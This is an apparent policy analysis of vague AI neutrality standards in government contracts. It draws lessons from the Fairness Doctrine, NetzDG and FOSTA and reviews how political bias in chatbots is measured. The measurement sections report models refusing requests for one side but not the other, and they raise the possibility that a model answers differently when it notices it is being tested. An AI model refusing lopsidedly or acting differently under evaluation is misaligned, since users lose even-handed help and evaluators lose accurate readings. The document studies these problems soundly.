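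According to *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, a regulator that begins with a standard can observe what firms do, infer their compliance costs and then set a more suitable requirement. Firms that guessed wrong must then adjust, so this approach works better when adjusting costs them little. By that reasoning, a broad standard is easier to defend for system prompts, which a developer can rewrite in an afternoon, than for training data.

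Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that a vague standard can secure some compliance even if it is never enforced. If a government never enforces a 65-mile-an-hour limit, drivers soon learn that it can't or won't. If it never enforces a ban on unreasonable speed, drivers can't tell whether officials are weak or found everyone's driving acceptable, so some may keep complying just in case. This helps a government with few staff, but when the conduct is lawful speech, such caution is hard to distinguish from a chilling effect.

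### How well the assumptions fit

The results in the example depend largely on the fixed penalty. If the firm instead paid 2 for every unit by which it fell short, it would choose exactly 5 at any level of uncertainty. At 4 per unit, it would choose about 5.7 with a standard deviation of 1 and 7.7 with a standard deviation of 4, so greater uncertainty would make it more cautious and never lead it to choose zero. Calfee and Craswell find that firms under-comply, and never over-comply, when they pay only for the extra harm caused by their breach.

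Real contracts mix these types of penalty. A cure period keeps the penalty for a first breach fairly small, while termination is close to all-or-nothing. In *Six Degrees of Graduation*, Raskolnikov lists effort to comply as one of six things a legal sanction can depend on. Where effort counts, as it does in GSA's "reasonable efforts" clause, a developer may get more protection from well-documented tests than from changing a single answer.

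The form of the penalty can also change who complies. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, model people who want to speak out against an authority that punishes some of the dissent it sees. If the punishment is uniform, only the boldest people with the strongest wish to dissent defy the authority. If the punishment grows with the offence and the authority misses some offences, people with moderate views risk small infractions while the strongest dissenters partly censor themselves. By analogy, an all-or-nothing loss of contracts might leave an openly ideological chatbot unchanged and make a mainstream one more cautious.

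Developers also don't know the odds, and even the basic scope of a law can confuse them. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined how people who share models on the platform Hugging Face refer to the European Union's AI Act. It describes a model owner who mistook a figure in non-binding guidelines for a threshold in the Act itself, and wrongly treated it as settling whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models covered the model.

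Developers' errors about neutrality may be partly systematic. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci show that rational people who don't know what is "reasonable" will estimate it partly from their own circumstances. If developers do the same with "neutral", a company whose staff mostly lean left will place the centre too far left, and it may break the standard while believing it complies.

Having several enforcers makes a firm more cautious if any one of them can trigger the whole loss. Suppose ten agencies judge a model independently, each with the same uncertain threshold (standard deviation 1), and a single adverse finding brings the full penalty of 10 because the other agencies hear about it. The developer would then choose about 7.7, instead of the 6.7 it would choose with one agency. If each agency could impose only a tenth of the penalty, the choice would stay at 6.7.

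The model also leaves out customers. If buyers valued neutrality enough to offset half the cost of caution, the firm facing a standard deviation of 4 would choose about 9.7 units of caution instead of 0. If they disliked guarded answers so much that caution cost 2 per unit, the firm would choose 0 even with a standard deviation of 1. A developer's market could matter more than the wording of the clause, and an observer who saw only the finished AI model would have trouble telling which had shaped it.

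Finally, a firm can decline to take part. A contract that brought in 8 before compliance costs would be worth signing if the threshold were certain or had a standard deviation of 1, but not if the standard deviation were 2, because the expected cost would then be 8.6. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) lists uncertainty over how to interpret new rules among the factors that can hamper AI development, and describes organisations avoiding regions with stricter regulation.

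A firm can also stay in the market and lobby. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that uncertainty can hurt a firm considerably even when it barely changes the firm's behaviour. Large companies therefore ask for clearer rules and will accept stricter ones to get them. In the paper's example, a firm would rather face a certain threshold of 7, at a cost of 7, than an uncertain one centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1, at a cost of 7.1. Baker and Raskolnikov also find that greater uncertainty can benefit firms that act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans.

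### Predictions that evidence could check

| Account | What an observer should see if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Calfee and Craswell, with a fixed penalty | Developers exceed a moderately vague standard, especially when they have much to lose. They ignore a very vague one with a small penalty. Clearer guidance reduces caution in the first case and increases it in the second. |
| The two-sided extension | Refusals rise for both sides' requests. If refusal is a breach, hedging rises instead. If developers expect one-sided enforcement, answers shift in one direction. |
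| Schauer | Models withhold clearly lawful answers, most of all where errors are likely, defence is expensive and no proof of intention is needed. |
| Penney | Different developers' answers become more alike, and models give more conforming answers instead of fewer answers. |
| Kaplow | Spending on legal advice rises at first. Behaviour moves closer to what officials want once they publish decisions or examples. |
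| Almendares and Gilbert | Developers keep complying with an unenforced standard for longer than they would with an unenforced rule. |
| Baker and Raskolnikov | Companies lobby for clear wording, even at the price of stricter duties, while changing their products only a little. |

The effect of reducing uncertainty is disputed. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that it tends to make firms take more compliant positions, whereas in the fixed-penalty example a firm that becomes more certain may reduce its caution from 7.35 to 5. The disagreement is partly about whether to measure caution or compliance, since the firm at 5 is less cautious but fully complies, while at 7.35 it still has a 12% chance of being in breach. A researcher would need to measure both how guarded a model's answers are and how often they break the standard.

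A lack of published penalties would be weak evidence of how developers had responded to the standard. In the model by Daymude and colleagues, an authority that tolerates no dissent, detects all of it and threatens a severe enough punishment silences everyone without punishing anyone. There would also be no penalties if developers had decided that nobody would ever enforce the standard. A better test would be to compare a developer's government and public models before and after a change in the contract wording, particularly if competitors without federal contracts had not changed their models over the same period.

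## Historical comparisons: what earlier content rules did to speakers

From 1949 to 1987 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, required them to treat public controversies fairly. Two economists compared what radio stations broadcast before and after the FCC dropped the requirement, a comparison that isn't yet possible for federal AI contracts. Germany's law on illegal social media posts, an American law on sex trafficking and the decency provision for arts grants allow rougher comparisons.

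### The Fairness Doctrine's two duties

The FCC's Fairness Doctrine required a station to cover "vitally important controversial issues" in its community and to give "a reasonable opportunity" for contrasting viewpoints on any controversial issue it covered. From 1963, a station that had sold time to one side sometimes had to give the other side time for free. The FCC largely let stations decide which issues to cover and how to balance them.

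The FCC almost never enforced the first duty. In its *Fairness Report* (1985), the agency could point to only one case in which it had faulted a station for ignoring an issue. Nearly all its orders went to stations that had covered an issue and, in the agency's view, neglected one side. A station therefore ran little risk if it played records and covered a few safe issues, but broadcasting a debate on abortion could bring a complaint about balance.

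*Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan 1984) traces how the FCC handled complaints. The FCC did not monitor broadcasts, so a case began only when someone complained. The complainant had to identify the broadcast, show that the issue was controversial and important, and explain why the station had not covered the other side anywhere in its programming. The FCC filed about half of all letters without acting on them. It answered about half of the rest with a five-page form explaining what more the complainant had to prove, and most recipients never wrote back.

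In the 1980 fiscal year, the FCC logged 10,301 fairness matters, asked stations to respond in 28 and ruled against the station in six. Most of the 10,301 were phone calls, but even if only a tenth were letters, stations lost fewer than 1% of the written complaints. The usual result was a letter of admonition or a request to explain how the station would restore balance. Goodale suggests in *End of Fairness At the FTC?* that complaints may have been scarce because most coverage was already balanced.

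The FCC thought the fairness doctrine deterred stations because even winning was expensive. KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, faced a complaint about its coverage of a bond issue for a world's fair. The agency took 20 months to clear the station, which by then had spent at least $20,000 on lawyers and about 480 hours of managers' and journalists' time. The legal bill alone equalled about 4% of the combined annual profits of Spokane's three television stations.

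The FCC could also refuse to renew a station's licence. In 1970 it did this, partly on fairness grounds, to WXUR, a Pennsylvania station run by a conservative preacher's group. A court upheld the decision because the owners had misled the agency about their plans. Rowan describes WXUR as blatantly excluding opposing views, but the FCC's hearing examiner had found it almost inconceivable that any station could have broadcast more varied opinions.

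### Who used the doctrine

The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine 8–0 in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A small Pennsylvania station had aired a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook. The station refused to give Cook free time to reply but offered to sell him fifteen minutes at its usual rate of $7.50. The Court called the danger of self-censorship speculative but said it would reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced coverage.

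They apparently did not know that Cook's complaint was part of a campaign. Drawing on a 1975 book by the broadcaster Fred Friendly, *"Chilling" the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998) describes how the Democratic National Committee monitored right-wing radio, helped Cook file his complaint and handed out kits on how to demand airtime. By the 1964 election, the campaign had sent stations 1,035 letters and won 1,678 hours of free time. Bill Ruder, who had served in President Kennedy's Commerce Department, said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. Most stations that carried the preacher's programme dropped it.

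The Nixon White House used the doctrine against its own critics, often just by threatening complaints. Charles Colson, a presidential aide, called or met the heads of CBS about once a month. In 1973, after a White House meeting, CBS dropped the analysis it had broadcast immediately after presidential speeches. The network's chairman denied giving in to pressure. CBS brought the analysis back some months later, after a memo about the meeting leaked.

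### The FCC changes its mind

In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine deterred the coverage it was supposed to encourage. The agency relied heavily on broadcasters' own accounts. A California radio manager, for instance, had cancelled a series on religious cults because of the likely cost of defending a complaint. Critics, including the ACLU, called this testimony self-serving, since broadcasters wanted to be rid of the doctrine. The FCC replied that journalists who admit to timidity risk their professional reputations. But that risk is much smaller when a whole industry makes the admission together. In 1974 the agency had found no credible evidence of this effect. By 1985 its chairman was Mark Fowler, who had worked on Ronald Reagan's campaigns, according to the Reagan Library's *Fairness Doctrine*.

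Groups that wanted to keep the fairness doctrine provided better evidence. The National Rifle Association and a glass-packaging trade group both told the FCC that stations had refused their advertisements on ballot measures for fear of having to give opponents free time. The Public Media Center, which helped activists use the doctrine, described a California campaign for deposits on drink containers. The campaigners wrote to all 500 stations in the state, demanded two free advertisements for every one the industry bought, and urged stations to avoid this by selling the industry no time. Fewer than a third of the stations sold it any. The Center may have exaggerated its success, and nobody recorded how many stations would have sold the time without the letter.

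### Radio after 1987

The FCC voted unanimously to end the Fairness Doctrine in August 1987, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *FCC Scraps 38-Yr. Fairness Doctrine for Broadcasters*. *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1997) used the repeal to test whether the doctrine had discouraged coverage. It tracked changes in the share of stations' formats devoted to news, talk and public affairs. If the doctrine had been making stations cover public issues, that share should have fallen after 1987.

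The share of AM radio stations with informational formats rose after the FCC abolished the Fairness Doctrine in 1987. Hazlett and Sosa report in their 1998 article that it went from 4.3% in 1975 to about 6.7% in 1987 and 27.6% in 1995. On FM, it rose only from 4.6% to 7.4% between 1975 and 1995. In 1981, the FCC had dropped its guidelines on how much non-entertainment programming a station should carry but kept the Fairness Doctrine, and that change had little effect.

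The gap between AM and FM is hard to explain by the repeal alone, because the repeal covered both. FM has better sound, and its audience overtook AM's in 1979. The number of FM stations doubled between 1975 and 1995. AM stations losing music listeners needed something else to broadcast, and talk doesn't need high fidelity. Hazlett and Sosa accept that AM was better suited to talk but argue that the repeal let AM stations use that advantage. The timing supports their argument, since AM formats changed little in the first eight years after FM took the lead.

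But in the late 1980s, satellites also made it cheap to send one programme to hundreds of stations, and toll-free numbers made national phone-ins practical. Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show went national in August 1988, a year after the repeal. A hit that big would probably have drawn imitators under any rules, although station managers might have hesitated to carry hours of one-sided commentary every day if they still had to air opposing views.

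The study has no comparison group, because no American stations stayed under the doctrine. It also measures formats, which don't show whether a station covered controversial issues or whether listeners heard both sides, as the doctrine intended. A talk station might offer advice about money, and the yearbook that supplied the data added a combined news/talk category only in 1990. In a passage that Econlib (2021) reproduces, Paul Matzko attributes talk radio's conservative lean to the government's support for public broadcasting, not to the end of the doctrine. The doctrine probably held back some talk programming, but nobody can say how much of AM's 21-point rise came from its repeal.

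### Germany's NetzDG

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. It required platforms with more than two million German users to act on complaints about posts that violated any of 22 existing criminal provisions, including those on insult and incitement to hatred. A platform had 24 hours to remove a manifestly unlawful post and usually seven days to deal with a less obvious one. The Federal Office of Justice could fine a platform up to €50 million, but only for systematic failures.

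Germany's NetzDG had no penalty for deleting a lawful post, so critics predicted that platforms would delete almost anything users reported. They seemed to be right in the first days, when Twitter and Facebook took down a post about Muslims by the far-right politician Beatrix von Storch, and Twitter suspended a satirical magazine that had mocked it. But Echikson and Knodt (2018), in *Germany's NetzDG*, found little sign of mass deletion in the companies' first reports. In the first half of 2018, Twitter removed about 11% of the items users reported under the law, Facebook 21% and YouTube 27%.

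Those rates can't rule out over-removal, since nobody outside the companies checked whether the deleted posts were illegal. Platforms also checked reported posts against their own rules before considering German law, and most removals appear to have happened at that first step (Tworek and Leerssen, 2019, *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law*). If a company tightened its own rules because of NetzDG, the extra deletions would look like ordinary moderation. Facebook received 1,704 complaints, while YouTube and Twitter each received more than 200,000, largely because Facebook's form was harder to find. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* finds that platforms may have removed hate speech faster, but that their reports contain too little information to be certain.

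Two later studies looked at the tweets themselves. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared followers of right-wing populist parties in Germany with similar users in Austria, where the law did not apply. Hateful German tweets about migration fell by about 10%, or roughly one insulting tweet per user every two months. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compared users who had posted the most toxic tweets before the law with other users. The first group's tweets about refugees became 19% less toxic. The platforms covered by the law gained users, and the researchers found no sign that people had stopped discussing controversial politics.

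The two studies differ on how far the effect spread. Andres and Slivko found no change in tweets on other topics, while Jiménez Durán and colleagues found a similar fall in toxicity overall. Both teams used software that scores how offensive a text is, not whether it is illegal. The scores would fall if Twitter deleted criminal threats or lawful insults, or if users chose milder words.

By contrast, *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* (Mchangama, 2024) reports that 99.7% of the comments deleted from the German Facebook pages it examined were legal. The study covered 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in the three countries, but the researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's administrator or the user had deleted a comment. At least 87.5% of deleted comments were legal on both platforms in every country, including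 France and Sweden, where NetzDG did not apply.

Platforms responded to the law by building complaint systems, and Google had about 100 people working only on NetzDG complaints. Yet by September 2021 only one fine had taken legal effect, €5 million against Facebook for an inaccurate compliance report. The law's wording may help explain why the predicted wave of deletions did not clearly appear. Moderators still had to make hard judgements about insults, but German courts had interpreted the offences it covered for decades. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) recommends basing moderation on existing law and keeping the rules clear and narrow.

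### FOSTA and the closed sections

An American law of the same period, usually called FOSTA, had a faster and more visible effect. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Congress made an exception in 2018 when it passed FOSTA to fight online sex trafficking. FOSTA made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases. It also let states and trafficking victims bring some claims that Section 230 had blocked.

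The Senate passed FOSTA, a bill against online sex trafficking, on 21 March 2018. Within two days, Craigslist closed its American personal ads, which included ordinary dating ads as well as ads for sex, saying it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. Reddit banned several forums about escorts the same week. Both sites acted before President Trump signed the bill on 11 April. Craigslist also closed the section where Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, found clients, and he joined a lawsuit against the law.

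Prosecutors rarely charged anyone with the new crime. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that the Justice Department had brought one case under it. In 2023, five years after the personal ads disappeared, a federal appeals court upheld the law but read it narrowly, as covering people who aid and abet prostitution.

The timing of Craigslist's decision and the company's explanation are enough to connect it to FOSTA, even without a control group. The law's effect on the wider market is harder to determine, because the authorities had seized Backpage, the leading site for sex ads, under older laws a few days before Trump signed FOSTA.

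### The arts endowment

The decency provision that the Supreme Court upheld in *Finley* had much less visible effect. After Congress passed it in 1990, the National Endowment for the Arts responded mainly by appointing more varied panels to judge applications. No study appears to isolate the provision's effect on who applied or what won, and its history would make such a study difficult. A federal court blocked the provision in 1992, and the Supreme Court restored it in 1998. In between, Congress cut the endowment's budget by almost 40% and ended most grants to individual artists. Either change could itself have reduced the number of provocative projects.

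The separate pledge that the endowment introduced in 1990 had a clearer effect. Grant winners had to promise in writing not to use the money for obscene work. Several refused, including Joseph Papp of the New York Shakespeare Festival, who turned down grants. A federal judge struck down the pledge in 1991, partly because it was vague. Artists had to decide whether to sign the pledge, whereas they could ignore a factor that panels weighed in private. The Energy Department's AI clause is closer to the pledge, because a supplier must promise neutral default behaviour before it gets the contract.

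### Neutrality rules for social media

Between 2019 and 2021, Republican politicians tried to impose political neutrality on social media companies. *Making the Fairness Doctrine Great Again* (Hazlett, 2018) quotes a conservative strategist who wanted to "scare the hell out of Google, Facebook, Twitter".

Senator Josh Hawley's 2019 bill would have taken Section 230 protection away from the largest platforms unless at least four of the five FTC commissioners certified them as neutral every two years. A platform could have failed for deliberately disfavouring a viewpoint or for moderation that affected one viewpoint disproportionately. The bill never came to a vote.

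In May 2020, two days after Twitter added fact-checking links to two of his posts about postal voting, President Trump signed an executive order on online censorship. The order started a process for asking the FCC for rules narrowing Section 230, and required agencies to review their advertising spending on online platforms. The FCC never issued the rules, and President Biden revoked the order a year later.

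In 2021 Florida and Texas passed the laws later challenged in *Moody*. Florida's law set fines of $250,000 a day for platforms that banned a candidate for statewide office, but a judge blocked it the day before it was due to take effect. The Texas law let users and the state attorney general sue over removals based on viewpoint. It was blocked at first, then was in force for about three weeks in May 2022 until the Supreme Court blocked it again.

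If these efforts changed how platforms behaved, they worked mostly as threats. Twitter showed little sign of being deterred. The day after Trump signed his order, it hid one of his posts behind a warning about glorifying violence, and in January 2021 it banned him. Facebook left the same post up, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already said that private companies should not censor politicians, so the order may have made no difference there.

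A later case looks more like a response to pressure. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. No law required this. Trump said "probably" when asked whether the changes were a response to his threats against Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Meta was also facing an antitrust trial against the FTC, but Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been biased and that the election marked a cultural turning point. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

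In December 1995, while Congress was still working on a ban on "indecent" material online, America Online barred the word "breast" from user profiles and chat room titles, which affected groups for breast cancer survivors. Hazlett and Sosa attribute this to the expected ban, though a company that wanted to attract families might have made the same mistake without it.

### Which features carry over to AI developers

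| Rule | Heaviest penalty | Who could start a case | Was it safe to withhold or remove speech? | Clearest change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness Doctrine | Loss of licence | Anyone, including political opponents | Mostly | Stations refused advertisements on ballot measures |
| NetzDG | €50 million fine | Any user could complain, but only the government could fine | Yes | Less hateful tweets |
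| FOSTA | Prison | Prosecutors, states and victims | Yes | Websites closed whole sections |
| Decency provision | No grant | The endowment | Not if the artist wanted a grant for the work | None measured |
| Florida and Texas laws | $250,000 a day in Florida, court orders in Texas | Users and state officials | No, because removal was the offence | None clear |

Speakers most clearly withdrew speech when it put at risk something worth much more to them. Craigslist gave up personal ads to protect the rest of its business, and stations gave up a few advertisements to avoid a dispute that could affect their next licence renewal. The size of the penalty on paper mattered less. Florida's fines were very large, but a court blocked them before any platform had to pay. These cases are too few and too different to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of being able to stay silent safely.

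Political answers are a small part of what most customers pay for, so an AI developer, like Craigslist, would lose little revenue by making them blander. But the developer has less at risk than a broadcaster did. An agency can end a contract, and under Energy's clause a false promise might lead to a fraud claim, but neither would stop the developer from selling its model to everyone else.

Complaints could be easier to bring than they were under the Fairness Doctrine. A radio listener had to show that a station had neglected one side in its overall programming, which could take weeks of listening. Someone who wants to embarrass a chatbot's developer can ask it hundreds of questions in an afternoon and publish the worst answer. Federal employees can report such answers under M-26-04, and anyone can send them to the FTC or a state attorney general. An organised campaign like the Democrats'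 in 1964 would therefore take little effort, although the complainants could not force an official to act.

It is less clear that silence would protect an AI developer. GSA's March draft barred some refusals, and OpenAI counts unjustified refusals as bias in its own tests. Balance is also less expensive for a chatbot, which can add the other side's argument in a few sentences at almost no cost, than it was for a station, which had to give up minutes it could have sold when it owed someone a reply. Developers are therefore more likely than station managers were to add balance instead of avoiding a subject, unless officials treat the added sentences as unsolicited ideological content.

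## Measurement experiments: whether tests of neutrality agree

A neutrality standard would be less vague if an official and a developer could test the same model and get the same result. Researchers mostly give models political questionnaires, compare answers to mirrored requests, ask ordinary users to rate answers for slant, or grade open-ended answers against a list of faults. Questionnaires and user ratings both tend to find that models lean left, but the methods often disagree about which models are the most neutral.

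### Questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a model a multiple-choice quiz written for people, score each answer as left or right, and average the scores. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes two common quizzes. In the Political Compass Test, respondents rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements. Pew's Political Typology Quiz places people on a spectrum from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

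Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models both quizzes, along with 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. Each model's answers were more like those of Democrats than those of Republicans on 57–63% of the survey questions.

Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 questions that divided the parties most and added a sentence saying that the person asking was a conservative Republican. The share of questions on which models sounded more like Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker was a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to 85–93%. The researchers suspect that models respond as if anyone giving them a political quiz wants a liberal answer. When asked which option an asker of unstated politics wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' favourite 75% of the time. The rise may also have been smaller than the fall partly because models that already gave mostly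 Democratic answers had little room to move left.

Small changes in wording also affect the results. *Only a Little to the Left* collected 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that measures of bias were often unstable, and that the Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5. Because few people ask a chatbot to fill in a quiz, *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) replaces the quiz with a multi-turn conversation and infers a model's opinions from how it reacts when the user argues back.

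### Prompt pairs

Anthropic published its prompt-pair test in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Anthropic also tested the models under different conditions, running Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

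The newest comparable scores come from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The researchers ran Anthropic's public prompts on later models and added a harder test of their own. They matched 50 subjects associated with the left to 50 associated with the right, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, and asked each model to argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong. They worded each request five ways, which made 1,000 pairs of requests.

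An AI judge then checked each pair of answers for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as harsher words or heavier caveats for one side. Phan and colleagues call the result Sentiment Consistency. In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead.

Their other score, Helpfulness Consistency, averages how helpful each answer was on its own. Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether a model treats the sides alike. A model that fully helped one side and partly helped the other would get the same score as one that gave each side an equal mix of full and partial help.

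### Ratings by users

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let the public decide what counted as slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked Americans to compare the anonymous answers in pairs. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements. Supporters of both parties noticed a slant towards Democrats and saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford's business school reports that users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

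With user ratings, researchers don't need an AI grader and don't have to decide where the political centre is. But raters can't notice a study that an answer leaves out, and they may mistake an unwelcome fact for bias. The researchers think the second problem is small here because most of their questions were about values. Their ratings also reflect how Americans saw models from early 2025 at the time, so they are weak evidence about current models.

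### Graded answers

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions for its October 2025 evaluation, covering 100 topics in five wordings that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the then-current GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models. Angrily liberal questions made the models less objective than angrily conservative ones did.

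OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias. That percentage is based on all answers, including recipes and computer code. If only one answer in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal a tenth of the political ones. An agency that uses a model to write about policy needs to know the rate among political answers, which can't be calculated from OpenAI's figure alone.

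### Separating viewpoint from accuracy

Executive Order 14319 requires both truthfulness and neutrality but does not say what a model should do when the evidence favours one side. David Rozado, a computer scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his work on forecasting, propose measuring the two separately in *Assessing Political Bias in AI Systems* (2026). Their project page, Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, defines viewpoint preference (VP) as a tendency to describe one side more favourably than the other. Epistemic integrity (EI) covers how fairly a model weighs evidence, recalls facts, makes forecasts and states each side's case. Ideological bias (IB) combines them:

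$$\text{IB} = \text{VP} \times (1 - \text{EI})$$

A model with a viewpoint preference of 0.6 would have a bias of 0.06 if its epistemic integrity were 0.9, but 0.30 if it were 0.5. Favouring one side therefore hardly counts as bias if the model is following the evidence. The formula works well for a question like whether vaccines cause autism, but less well for abortion, because a model could get every fact right, take a side on moral grounds, and still have a bias of zero.

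Rozado has since run "turnabout tests" on thirty models. A tester shows a model the same kind of evidence twice, changes only the political cue, and checks whether the model's judgement changes. Manifund reports a modest left lean when the cue was the politics of the person behind a proof, a piece of code or a CV, and this lean shrank in more capable models. The lean was larger when the cue was in the material itself, such as whether a policy's results favoured the left or the right, and more capable models did no better. Telling models to be rigorous or to ignore politics helped only partly. These results are better evidence of bias than a questionnaire score, because better evidence on one side can't explain the difference.

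### The same model on different tests

Phan and colleagues ran several tests on the same models, so their results are the most useful for comparing methods. The table's last column shows results from a test in which each model chose between US policy proposals. These choices placed the model on a scale with American politicians, whose preferences another AI model had simulated. Joe Biden is at −9.4 on this scale and Mitt Romney at +9.5.

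| Model | Even-handedness on Anthropic's prompts | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Policy position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% | Left out because it refused so often |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% | Not reported |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% | +3.0 |

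Grok 4.3 is closest to the middle on policy but scores by far the lowest on even-handedness. A model with a moderate mix of policy preferences can still write much better essays for one side. An agency that measured neutrality by policy position would rank Grok first of the three models with a position, but an agency that used Anthropic's prompts would rank it last.

Llama 4 had a similar split result in 2025. It was the closest of six models to the centre on Törnberg and Schimmel's run of the Political Compass Test, but it had the lowest score in Anthropic's evaluation. Two tests also ranked two of OpenAI's older models in opposite order. OpenAI found o3 more biased than GPT-4o, whereas Phan and colleagues gave o3 the better average across their two scores, 61.0% to GPT-4o's 40.4%. Most of that gap comes from helpfulness, because o3 was much more willing to argue the side it was given.

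Researchers also disagree about whether open models, whose weights anyone can download, are more biased than closed ones. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* covered ten models and found more political bias in the open ones. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed models scored markedly higher for cultural progressivism. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond partisan leaning*, found that openness did not strongly predict a model's political behaviour.

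### Why the results differ

Results depend heavily on what the tester asks. GPT-5.5 was even-handed on 90% of Anthropic's pairs, which mostly request opposite positions on one issue, but scored 38% for sentiment on Phan and colleagues' pairs, which compare different subjects. Some of those subjects are poorly matched, such as systemic racism with rugged individualism, or Whole Foods with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. A fair writer might describe the two in different terms. Anthropic had warned that the more features a test compares, the fewer models will pass it.

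The wording of a request affects measured neutrality even when the subject stays the same. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71% for sentiment when the request began "Argue that" and 18% when it began "Tell me how". *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared prompts built from a fixed template with more natural ones written by another model. On a scale from −2 (siding entirely with urgent climate action) to +2, GPT 5.4 mini's answers to supposedly neutral requests for information averaged −1.63 for the templated prompts and −0.39 for the natural ones. The model apparently treated the template's phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" as implying that the problem was serious.

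Chalkidis also found that AI models recognised the templated prompts as artificial more readily than people did. A model that notices it is being tested might answer differently than it would with a real user, but Chalkidis did not test this.

AI graders add their own errors. When Sakhawat and colleagues asked models to classify news articles, the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models recognised far-left content 19.2% of the time and far-right content 2.0% of the time. A grader that made the same mistake with neutral content could mark a neutral chatbot down for leaning left.

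Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. But graders can agree because they make the same mistake. They also sometimes apply the same instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but never did what the user asked. The graders differed most on Llama 4.

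Phan and colleagues had four models judge the same answers. They report that the ranking held across judges. Their own specially trained model came first every time, but the order of the six leading commercial and open models changed. On the average of the two scores, GPT-5.5 came first among the six when it was the judge and fourth under each of the other three judges. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first when it was the judge, but also when Gemini was. Claude ranked itself last, so the results don't show that models generally favour themselves. The top four were often within about two points of each other, close enough for a change of judge to reorder them.

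*Polistemics* (2026) reduces the grader's discretion in a test about German political parties. The grader answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response adds charged language or softens what a party said, and fixed rules turn the grader's replies into a score. Someone still has to write the rules, but a developer could read them and dispute a particular reply by the grader.

Testers also score refusals in different ways. Suppose a model receives 50 prompt pairs, refuses ten of the right-leaning requests and handles everything else evenly. Chalkidis leaves refusals out of the average, so the model would look neutral. A prompt-pair test would pass it on 40 of the 50 pairs, or 80%. OpenAI would count each unjustified refusal as a biased answer. In the policy test, Phan and colleagues counted Claude's refusals as an even split between the two proposals, which probably moved Claude's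 score towards the middle.

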